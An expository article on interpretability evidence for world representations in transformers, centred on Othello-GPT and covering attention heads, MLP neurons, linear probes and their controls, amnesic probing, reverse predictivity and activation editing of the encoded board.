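# Evidence for internal representations in transformers: linear probes, attention heads and MLP neurons

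## What it means to say that a transformer represents something

Othello-GPT is a small transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built it to study whether a network that learns to continue sequences only memorises surface statistics or also forms an internal model of the process that generates the sequences. Each transcript lists the squares played, such as C4 and C3, but doesn't include the board, the rules or the colour of any disc. Othello-GPT still continues transcripts with legal moves almost every time, which raises the question of whether it computes the state of the board internally.

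Researchers usually approach such questions with a linear probe. They record the vectors the model produces while processing an input, leave the model unchanged, and train a linear classifier to predict some property, such as the colour of the disc on D4, from those vectors. The classifier predicts the property from how far each recorded vector extends along a learned vector, called the probe direction. A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the model works, so researchers also look for structural evidence, which consists of findings about what particular parts of the model do.

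### Othello and Othello-GPT

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a disc of their own colour on an 8-by-8 board that starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares. Each move must enclose an unbroken straight line of one or more opposing discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The mover then flips all the discs the move encloses. A player without a legal move forfeits the turn, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

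The game is a useful test because discs flip, so anyone who wants to know the colour of a square has to work through the flips. In the sample game in World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black opens on C4, which turns the white disc on D4 black. White answers on C3 and turns it white again. D4 has changed colour twice, but it can never appear in the transcript because the central squares are full from the start.

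Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The vector for each token starts out random, so it contains no information about which squares are neighbours, such as C4 and C5. The network is trained to predict the next move from the moves so far. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller collection of championship games. On games outside the training data, the top prediction of the random-move version was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

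To test whether the network had memorised its transcripts, the researchers removed a quarter of the game tree, every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and trained the network again. Its error rate on the missing games was 0.02%. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes this as strong evidence against the view that Othello-GPT is a look-up table, a stored list that pairs inputs with outputs, but adds that tests of this type do not by themselves establish representation. There are two reasons for caution. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so the reduced training set still contained some of the boards in the test. A network might also handle new transcripts by using many rules of thumb that do not together represent the board.

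### The parts of a transformer

At every position in the sequence, which in Othello-GPT means at every move, the model maintains a vector called the residual stream. It begins as the embedding of the token, a vector that the model learned for that token. Each layer then adds the outputs of its attention heads, and after that the output of a block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_h \text{Att}_h(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

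Othello-GPT has eight layers with eight heads each, and its residual stream has 512 dimensions. Because layers only ever add, the stream at the end is the sum of the embedding and everything that the heads and neurons have written along the way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own; the parts of the model exchange information by writing into it and reading from it through linear maps. (Real transformers also rescale the stream before each reading, which the formulas here leave out.)

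Attention heads move information from one position to another. For a head with query, key, value and output matrices $W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O$, and leaving aside a constant scale factor,

$$A = \text{softmax}(x^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x), \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of the head's attention at position $i$ that falls on position $j$, and the array $A$ is the attention pattern. The product $W_Q^{T} W_K$, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there and writes. Elhage and colleagues found that if a single head in a one-layer language model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because neither circuit depends on all three words.

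A neuron in the MLP works at one position only. It has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights:

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{contribution to the stream} = a\, w_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\max(0, z)$, which gives zero for negative values and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron fires when the stream points far enough along $w_{\text{in}}$, and then adds a multiple of $w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, or 2,048 for a 512-dimensional stream. The two weight vectors can be informative even without running the model. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and suggested that these neurons may delete information that an earlier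 layer wrote.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into one score, or logit, per token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since the final stream is a sum, so is every logit. If $w_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $t$, then

$$\text{logit}_t = w_t \cdot x_{\text{final}} = \sum_{c} w_t \cdot c$$

where $c$ runs over the embedding and the outputs of all heads and neurons. Direct logit attribution consists in reading off the individual terms: how much did this neuron raise or lower the score of F5? Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, point out that the same decomposition works for any linear function of the stream. It therefore works for the output of a linear probe as well, and one can ask which head supplied the signal that the probe picks up. The method has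 a blind spot. It registers only what a component contributes directly, so a head that prepares the input for a later neuron may score close to zero and still be indispensable.

Ablation covers part of that gap. The experimenter replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the model gets:

$$\Delta = \text{loss}(c \rightarrow \bar{c}) - \text{loss}(c)$$

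The same can be done to a direction or a plane in the stream. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan and removed the part of the stream that encodes the direction of the destination. The model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant goals, so it evidently uses that part of the stream to choose a route and not to determine which turns are legal. If a removal has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because another component may do the same job.

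### Activations, behaviour and weights

It is easy to confuse three things when discussing what is "inside" a transformer. The first is its activations, the vectors it produces on a particular input, which make up activation space. The second is the behaviour of a component on given inputs, such as the positions a head attends to or the moves at which a neuron fires. The third is its weights, the learned parameters, which stay the same for every input.

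Attention patterns cause the most confusion, partly because engineers often call the entries of $A$ "attention weights". They are not weights in this sense, because the model computes them afresh for each input. Only the QK and OV matrices are fixed. The QK matrix alone doesn't determine the pattern, at least beyond the first layer, because it acts on a residual stream that earlier layers have already changed. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which one runs an attention-only transformer, records all its attention patterns, and runs it again with the patterns frozen. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so everything nonlinear in such a model is in the attention patterns.

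For example, Nanda and colleagues report all three kinds of finding on how Othello-GPT registers that a square is empty. Starting with the weights, they multiplied the embedding of each move by the OV matrices of heads in the first layer and compared the result with the probe direction for "this square is empty". The average cosine similarity over the 60 squares was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. So when one of these heads copies a move, it writes something close to "not empty" for that square.

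This calculation used no games, so it doesn't show whether the heads attend to the relevant move during play. To test that, the researchers turned to activations. They assembled 4,569 partial games that contained a chosen move, such as A4, and made a second version of each with that move replaced by a different one. They then measured how far each first-layer head shifted the probe's estimate that A4 was empty. Which heads mattered depended on who had played A4. The attention patterns explain this, because some heads attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is and others only to the opponent's moves. The three kinds of evidence are consistent here, and each provides information that the others don't.

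### Four claims in one

To say that Othello-GPT represents the board is to claim that its activations contain information about the board, that the model computed this information rather than passing along something already in the input, that later parts of the model use it, and that its structure matches the structure of the board. Evidence for one of these four claims is often weak evidence for the others.

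Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer definitions that sharpen the claims about presence, computation and use. They cut the network in two, with $f_1$ leading from the input to some intermediate activations and $f_2$ from there to the output. Let $\alpha$ be the process that turns a state of the world $w$ into input data (a game into a transcript), and let $\varphi$ map the same state to a simplified model of it (the contents of 64 squares). The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function $g$ such that

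$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

If $g$ has to be linear, it is a linear probe.

The claim of presence needs the word "simple" because a property's presence is an interesting finding only when the property is easy to read out. Philosophers and engineers often measure information as the reduction of uncertainty, $I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, where $H(X)$ is the average surprise in observing $X$ and $H(X|Y)$ is the surprise that remains once $Y$ is known. By that measure, a list of moves already contains everything about the board, because the rules determine the position from the moves.

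Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count a property as computed only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. They call a world model that passes this test "learned". In Othello-GPT, whether a square is occupied fails the test, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its token has appeared, which is a linear function of the input. The colours of the discs cannot be read from the input in this way. Language models are a harder case because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography. A probe that recovers the location of cities from a language model's activations therefore does not yet show that the model computed anything. A similar problem arises with the output, since a probe in the last layer that predicts whether F5 is legal may be reading the answer that the model is about to give. The definition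 of an "emergent" world model excludes such cases by requiring that no simple function recover the property from the output either. To find out which heads and neurons computed a property that passes both tests, one has to examine those components.

A network's activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. If the rest of the network reads only one part of the activations, a perfect representation of the board could sit in the other part without affecting any move. Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* makes the general distinction between the dimensions along which a medium can vary and the dimensions to which the operations on it are sensitive. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) presents a sceptic's objection that gives a reason to expect correlates the network uses only partly or not at all. The sceptic argues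 that any model that predicts a complex process efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with variables of that process, so finding such a correlation does not yet show that the internal variable is *about* anything.

The standard reply is to change the activations and check whether the output changes. In a network trained on Amazon reviews, one neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. Holding it at zero made the network write negative text, and holding it at one made it write positive text. Editing the board encoded in Othello-GPT shifts the predicted moves towards those legal on the edited board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept both a complete version of this condition, in which the internal model determines the whole output, and a partial one, in which it determines some aspect of the output. The sentiment neuron meets only the partial version, since it affects a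 review's tone but does not determine the next letter.

Matching the board's structure takes more than reading all 64 squares correctly, because the legality of a move depends on how squares line up. C3, D4 and E5 lie on one diagonal, which is why White's reply in the sample game flipped a disc. If the model's structure matches the board's, something in it should connect these squares to each other in a way that it does not connect C3 with H4. The match need not follow the categories a person would choose. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT encodes discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, rather than as black and white. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, considers it typical of deep learning systems to be misaligned with the natural variables of a domain and to have competence spread over locally reliable fragments. Othello-GPT's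 encoding looks sensible, though, because legality depends on whose turn it is.

All four claims are matters of degree. The equations hold only approximately in any real network, and a model may combine an internal board with shortcuts that bypass it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg interpret the existing studies of Othello-GPT as evidence of this mixture.

### Correspondence and exploitation

The conditions on structure and use have a longer history in the philosophy of mind. On one family of accounts, an internal structure represents an external one partly because internal states can be paired with external things so that relations among the states preserve the pattern of relations among the things. The usual example is a set of cells in the rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active at a particular place, and cells for adjacent places excite each other strongly, so the connections between cells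 mirror the layout of the surroundings. The internal relation (excitation) need not be the same as the external relation it corresponds to (nearness).

Correspondence alone is too weak a test of representation. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, Shea (2014) argues that almost any structure corresponds to almost any other if we can freely choose which internal relations to count, and that even a clear correspondence often plays no part in how a system uses its representations. Shea therefore counts only correspondences that the system exploits. For example, if neurons differed slightly in colour and their hues happened to mirror some relation in the environment, the hues would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

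Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides exploitation into two questions about a network. Is later processing causally sensitive to the internal relation? And does the system's success depend on how well that relation corresponds to the external one? Williams uses the example of a frog to show why the second question is needed. Distances in the activity of the frog's neurons might by chance mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and its brain might even be sensitive to those neural distances, but the asteroids do nothing to explain how the frog catches flies. Williams proposes artificially tightening or loosening the correspondence to see whether performance rises or falls, which for Othello-GPT would mean the share of predictions that are legal. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same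 pair of conditions to their taxi model. They cite its encoding of intersections and streets as evidence of correspondence. Their evidence of exploitation is an edit that moved the taxi's encoded position and changed the next turn accordingly.

Yetman's conditions are somewhat different. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman intends these conditions to be jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether all are necessary. A state can carry information through an ordinary correlation as well as through a matching structure. Yetman also rejects the link between representation and success. A traveller whose map of Toronto has its compass rose reversed will reliably get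 lost, but it would be odd to conclude that the traveller has no map. The disagreement matters in practice when a model with an accurate internal state performs badly. Yetman can attribute the failure to how the rest of the model uses a genuine representation, whereas an account tied to success has to point to other occasions on which the same state helped.

Some critics doubt that any of this could give a model trained only on text a representation of the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands, learns the statistics of the messages and eventually answers them convincingly. They argue that the octopus cannot connect the signal for "coconut" with the thing, because it has never encountered one. The same objection would apply to Othello-GPT, which has never encountered a disc. Williams replies that training on text does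 not rule out content about the world, but concedes that an apparent match with the world may be a by-product of a match with the statistics of the text, and asks for experiments that can distinguish the two.

In Othello the two are unusually hard to separate, which weakens the objection. The legal continuations of a transcript depend on the earlier moves only through the current position and the player to move, so the board is the most compact summary of the text's statistics. This isn't true of ordinary prose about Paris or coconuts. A critic can still say that Othello-GPT represents an abstract pattern in its transcripts and not a game that people play with discs. Findings about heads and neurons cannot settle that dispute, and Yetman deliberately leaves it open by setting conditions that apply equally to features of the world and features of the input.

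## What a linear probe can and cannot show

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers probed language models for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. They usually took a probe's high accuracy as evidence that a layer encoded the property, but how much high accuracy shows is still disputed. In Othello-GPT, for example, researchers first failed to find the board state with a linear probe, then succeeded on the same network after relabelling the squares.

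### Training the probe

For each square, a linear probe computes three scores from the residual stream $x$ and turns them into probabilities:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx), \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{3 \times 512}$$

Each row of $W$ belongs to one possible content of the square, such as black, white or empty. Training requires recorded vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the true contents $y_1, \dots, y_N$, which a short program can work out from the moves. It adjusts $W$ to minimise the cross-entropy, the average surprise at the true answers:

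$$L(W) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to all three rows does not change the probe's output. The meaningful directions are therefore differences between rows, such as the row for "mine" minus the row for "yours".

Nanda and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, with 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304 weights to cover the whole board. They had 3.5 million games, but the probes converged after about 100,000 training samples. They measured accuracy on 1,000 games held out from training, which guards against a probe that has only memorised its training examples.

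### From black and white to mine and yours

Li and colleagues probed for black, white and empty, and their linear probes did badly. Even in the best layer the error was 20.4%. Always answering "empty" would have been wrong 47% of the time, so the probes had picked up something, but the same probes on an untrained copy of the network were wrong only 27% to 29% of the time. The researchers then tried a probe with one hidden layer,

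$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\, \text{ReLU}(W_2\, x))$$

and the error fell to 1.7%. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, though not in a simple linear form.

The linear probes probably detected little more than which squares were occupied, which is already a linear function of the moves. A probe that always identified empty squares correctly but assigned each disc a random colour would be wrong on half of the 47% of squares that hold a disc, or 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes did only slightly better.

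Nanda and colleagues used the same network and type of probe but changed the labels. On odd moves, when Black plays, they labelled black discs "mine" and white discs "yours", and on even moves they did the reverse. Linear probes trained on these labels reached 99% accuracy by the middle of the network and 99.6% at best, while probes trained on the old labels stayed at about 75%. A baseline that always chose the most common content of a square at a given point in the game was right 61.8% of the time.

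The two sets of labels differ only by a swap on every second move, but for a linear probe that makes all the difference. Let $m = 1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $m = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t = 1$ when Black is to move and $t = -1$ when White is. The disc is black exactly when $m$ and $t$ are equal. A linear probe that has only these two quantities to work with computes a score $am + bt + c$, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

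$$a + b + c > 0, \quad -a - b + c > 0, \quad a - b + c < 0, \quad -a + b + c < 0$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $c > 0$, and adding the last two gives $c < 0$, so no such probe exists. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) problem, a standard example of a problem that a network with one hidden layer can solve but a linear classifier cannot.

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspects that the two-layer probe read whose turn it was and whose disc was on the square, and combined the two to work out whether the disc was black or white. In support of this, a linear probe for black and white was almost perfectly accurate when trained on odd moves alone or on even moves alone, and it worked reasonably well on the other moves once its output was reversed. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, had predicted an underlying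 linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, had expected a genuinely nonlinear one.

A probe's accuracy depends on how the researcher defines the feature as well as on the activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. They list features for which no relabelling is known to help a linear probe, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent. It is also hard to know in advance which features to probe for. Othello-GPT's activations turned out to encode which discs the latest move had flipped, and probes detected this with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed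 cases against false alarms) of up to 97%. In Sudoku, a researcher can probe for rows, columns and boxes as well as for single cells.

### Four rival explanations of a successful probe

When a linear probe recovers a property from almost every input, there are five possible explanations. The most natural is that the model computed the property and stored it along the probe direction for later use.

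A probe may compute a feature itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. In the extreme case that Nanda describes, the probe is a powerful second network that extracts the moves from the activations and works out the board from them. The XOR is a milder case, in which Othello-GPT supplies the turn and the owner of the disc, and the probe combines them to get the colour. A linear probe can compute much less, but it can still memorise an answer for each word or move if the activations identify which word or move it is.

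A probe may also succeed because the activations are so rich that it can decode almost anything from them. When a network spreads its input over hundreds of nonlinear features, a linear probe may find a weighted sum of them that matches the property, even though the network has no specific representation of it.

A probe can also read a quantity that is only correlated with the one being studied. In Othello, the number of moves played is informative about the board, and later layers contain quantities that the network computed from the board. Sion (2026) ran into this problem in *Before the Choice* when trying to decode the path that a language model had not chosen in a symbolic task. The chosen path could be enough to identify the other by elimination. Sion then built pairs of tasks with identical cues for this shortcut, and decoding accuracy was 52.1%, statistically indistinguishable from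 chance (50%).

The information a probe finds may also be unused, either because it is a side effect of another computation or because an earlier layer needed it but later layers don't use it. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained identical transformers on Othello and on simplified versions of the game. They could decode the board well from every model, but editing the board representation worked less well with each simplification of the rules.

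### What the controls exclude

The oldest control is to probe an untrained network with the same architecture. If the probe does just as well there, training contributed nothing. Li and colleagues' two-layer probes had errors of 25% to 26% on untrained copies of Othello-GPT, against 1.7% on the trained one. This makes it unlikely that the probe computed the board state by itself, or that the activations of any network this size would have been rich enough for it to succeed. It doesn't rule out an intermediate case, in which the trained network does part of the computation and the probe does the rest. The XOR appears to be such a case.

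Comparisons with untrained networks also need care. Li and colleagues' linear probes were right 71% to 73% of the time on an untrained network, whereas Nanda and colleagues' were right only 34% to 37% of the time. Always answering "empty" should score about 53%, which suggests that Nanda and colleagues' baseline probes had not learned to do even that. Li and colleagues' figures are the fairer baseline, and against them the trained network's advantage is smaller, though still very large.

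Control tasks test more directly whether the probe does the computing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, and trained probes to identify parts of speech. For the control they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred. Nothing in the language model could have prepared for these tags, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

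| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have done almost as well with meaningless tags. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

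*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but argues that this control task is too unlike language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, and the paper considers the task relatively trivial. High selectivity shows that a probe is bad at memorising words, but it doesn't show that the probe computes nothing.

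Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice knows both the activations and the labels, Bob knows only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of $n_1$ labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, after which they retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible labels, the total length of the message is

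$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b \ge 2}\ \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $q_b$ is the probability that the probe trained on all blocks before block $b$ gives to the true label. The message is short if the probe predicts well after seeing few examples. On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was actually better at the random tags than at the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173. One layer up, the accuracies were 91.9% and 97.5%, and the message lengths 515 and 96 kilobits. Description length thus exposes memorisation that accuracy can hide, and Voita and Titov found it much less sensitive than accuracy to the size of the probe.

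Neither method rules out that the probe relies on a correlated quantity. To rule out a particular correlate, a researcher has to identify it and hold it constant. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will yield the right answer when patched into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only their position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Position cannot explain that difference, though some other correlate still might.

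In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from the activations of BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides, to test whether the model uses that information. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always giving the most common answer. The rest of the model then predicted words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead, because any such change might harm the predictions.

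| Property removed | Accuracy of the probe | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT's final layer encodes where phrases begin, but removing that information does no harm when BERT can see the word it has to predict. In this setting, probe accuracy was practically unrelated to the damage done by removal across all six properties the researchers tested. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered prediction accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. This suggests that BERT hardly uses the information at the final layer, though earlier layers may well have relied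 on it.

Removal is harder to interpret when a property takes up many directions. To erase grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing that many at random was nearly as destructive, so the result shows little about grammar. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that this removal procedure also changes the activations in random ways unrelated to the target, and that two newer methods remove information more precisely. Even a precise method removes only what a linear probe could have found. Activation edits instead leave the information in place and change its value.

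### Predicting the activations from the world

The explanation that activations are simply rich has received less attention than the others, and Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give it a mathematical form. They consider a network that produces $d$ features from an input, and $k$ underlying factors $z$, such as the positions of objects in a picture. Their first result, which follows from earlier work on random features, is that a linear probe can recover the factors from features that nobody has trained, provided there are enough of them. An average squared error of at most $\epsilon$ is achievable with probability $1 - \delta$ once

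$$d \ge \frac{k\,K^2 B^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

where $K$ limits the size of each feature and $B$ measures how complicated the factors are as functions of the input. The proof is short. If a factor is not too complicated, it equals a weighted average over all the random features that one could have drawn. With $d$ actual draws, the probe can form the corresponding sample average, and its squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$.

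How much this matters in practice depends on $B$. A single move far back in the transcript can abruptly change the colour of an Othello disc, so $B$ may well be very large. The failure of Li and colleagues' probes on untrained networks suggests that 512 dimensions are far too few. For smoother properties, such as the position of an object, a few hundred might be enough.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose to run the probe backwards as well. An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the activations, and its $R^2$ is the share of the factors' variance that it accounts for. Reverse predictivity is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the factors accounts for. If one writes the activations as $f(x) = Az(x) + \mu + r(x)$, where $\mu$ is a constant and the remainder $r$ is uncorrelated with the factors, then

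$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{\text{tr}\!\left(A\,\text{Cov}(z)\,A^{T}\right)}{\text{tr}\!\left(A\,\text{Cov}(z)\,A^{T}\right) + \text{tr}\,\text{Cov}(r)}$$

The numerator is the variance due to the factors, and the denominator is the total variance. Suppose 2 of 100 dimensions each hold one factor, the other 98 hold unrelated information, and all 100 have the same variance. An ordinary probe recovers both factors perfectly, so its $R^2$ is 1, but the reverse $R^2$ is only 0.02. Kutluozen and colleagues use the term "linear world model" only for networks in which the factors account for most of the variance, which means the reverse $R^2$ is close to 1.

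They tested the measure in a simulation in which they knew the factors. Each input was a point in a square, disguised by 256 random cosine functions of its two coordinates. A small network received the cosines and had to report the coordinates through a linear readout. With 1,024 features, all the networks allowed essentially perfect linear decoding, including untrained ones:

| Network | Ordinary $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ |
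|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 |

Untrained networks came close to perfect decoding with only about 100 features, so the theoretical result can apply at realistic sizes, at least to a problem with two smooth factors. Weight decay penalises large weights, and reading a coordinate from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights, so weight decay favours networks in which the coordinates account for most of the variance. The two trained networks solve the task equally well and differ only in what their activations contain besides the coordinates.

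To test real models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 20,000 cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, half in an underwater style and half in a Western style. They tried to decode the twelve position coordinates from DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. The ordinary $R^2$ was 0.88. An untrained copy scored 0.33, but this doubled to 0.66 when the researchers tuned the penalty on the probe's weights, so a poorly fitted baseline can make a trained network look better than it is. Reverse predictivity separated the two networks much more clearly, with scores of 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for the untrained copy.

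A score of 0.18 is low in absolute terms, but the highest possible score was below 1, because twelve factors can account for no more variance than the twelve directions in which the activations vary most. For the underwater scenes this maximum was 0.61. DINOv3 reached 35% of it, compared with 5% for the untrained copy. The probe directions also carried over in part from one drawing style to the other, with the correlation between decoded and true positions falling from 0.91 to 0.65 in DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained copy. Training had clearly organised the activations around position to some extent, although most of their variance came from other things.

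Reverse predictivity is hard to use as a simple score. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, the ordinary $R^2$ rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while the reverse $R^2$ fell from 0.26 to 0.17. The larger models evidently represented position better but also represented many other things. On two standard sets of test images, the factors could be decoded better from trained networks than from untrained ones, yet the trained networks had a lower reverse $R^2$ because the untrained networks' activations varied in only a few directions, which raised the ceiling on their reverse $R^2$ nearly to 1.

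The measure also relies on a strict definition, which a network can fail even if it represents and uses every factor. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure undervalues features with little variance and that a low score rules out only their own strict kind of world model. For example, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network trained to classify the same inputs by two properties, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer computed both linearly from the same activations. Yet the easy property accounted for more than 50% of the variance in those activations and the hard one for about 5%, partly because the network learned the easy property first.

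Language models show a similar gap between variance and use. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the residual stream's variance after the third block. In Mistral, a larger model, the 128 directions with the most variance in the middle of the network had only 4% overlap with the 128 that best predicted the activations near its end. Even if the board accounted for only a small share of the variance in Othello-GPT, that would not show that it is a by-product.

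Kutluozen and colleagues expect variance to have one practical effect. They predict that in networks that fail their tests, edits along a probe direction will still work on familiar inputs but will become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar combinations of factors.

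## Changing activations along a probe direction

If Othello-GPT uses the board that a probe decodes, changing the encoded board in the middle of a run should change the moves it predicts. With a linear probe, the simplest such edit adds a multiple of the probe direction $p$ to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

The sign of $\alpha$ determines whether the edit adds or removes the property, and its size determines how strongly. The edit always changes the probe's score by $\alpha\, p \cdot p$, so this change is not evidence about the network. The edit tests whether later parts of the network respond. For example, a neuron with input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ receives an input that differs by $\alpha\, w_{\text{in}} \cdot p$. If no later part reads a direction that overlaps with $p$, the predictions stay the same.

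In Othello, the rules determine how the predictions should change. In the sample game, Black opens on C4 and turns D4 black, and White can then play C3, C5 or E3. If D4 were still white, C3 would be illegal, C5 and E3 would stay legal, and B4, D6 and F4 would become legal. An edit that changes D4 from "yours" to "mine" should change the predictions in the same way. Every move must flip at least one disc, so no legal game leads to the edited board, and the network cannot have memorised what follows it.

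### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues used their probe with one hidden layer, which has no single direction for a disc. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the desired board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's output and $L$ its cross-entropy. The researchers edited only the vectors at the latest move, which the network uses to predict the next move. Attention heads in later layers can still copy information about the original board from earlier positions, so they repeated the edit after every layer from a chosen layer onwards. In one example, a disc flipped after the fifth layer returned to its original colour one layer later, and they needed further edits to make the change last.

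They tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. If the edited board allowed $N$ moves, they compared the network's top $N$ predictions with those moves and counted both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed, so each wrong prediction counts twice. Without an edit, the network averaged 2.68 errors on reachable boards and 2.59 on unreachable ones. Editing from the fourth layer upwards reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06, or about one wrong move per 17 reachable boards and one per 33 unreachable boards.

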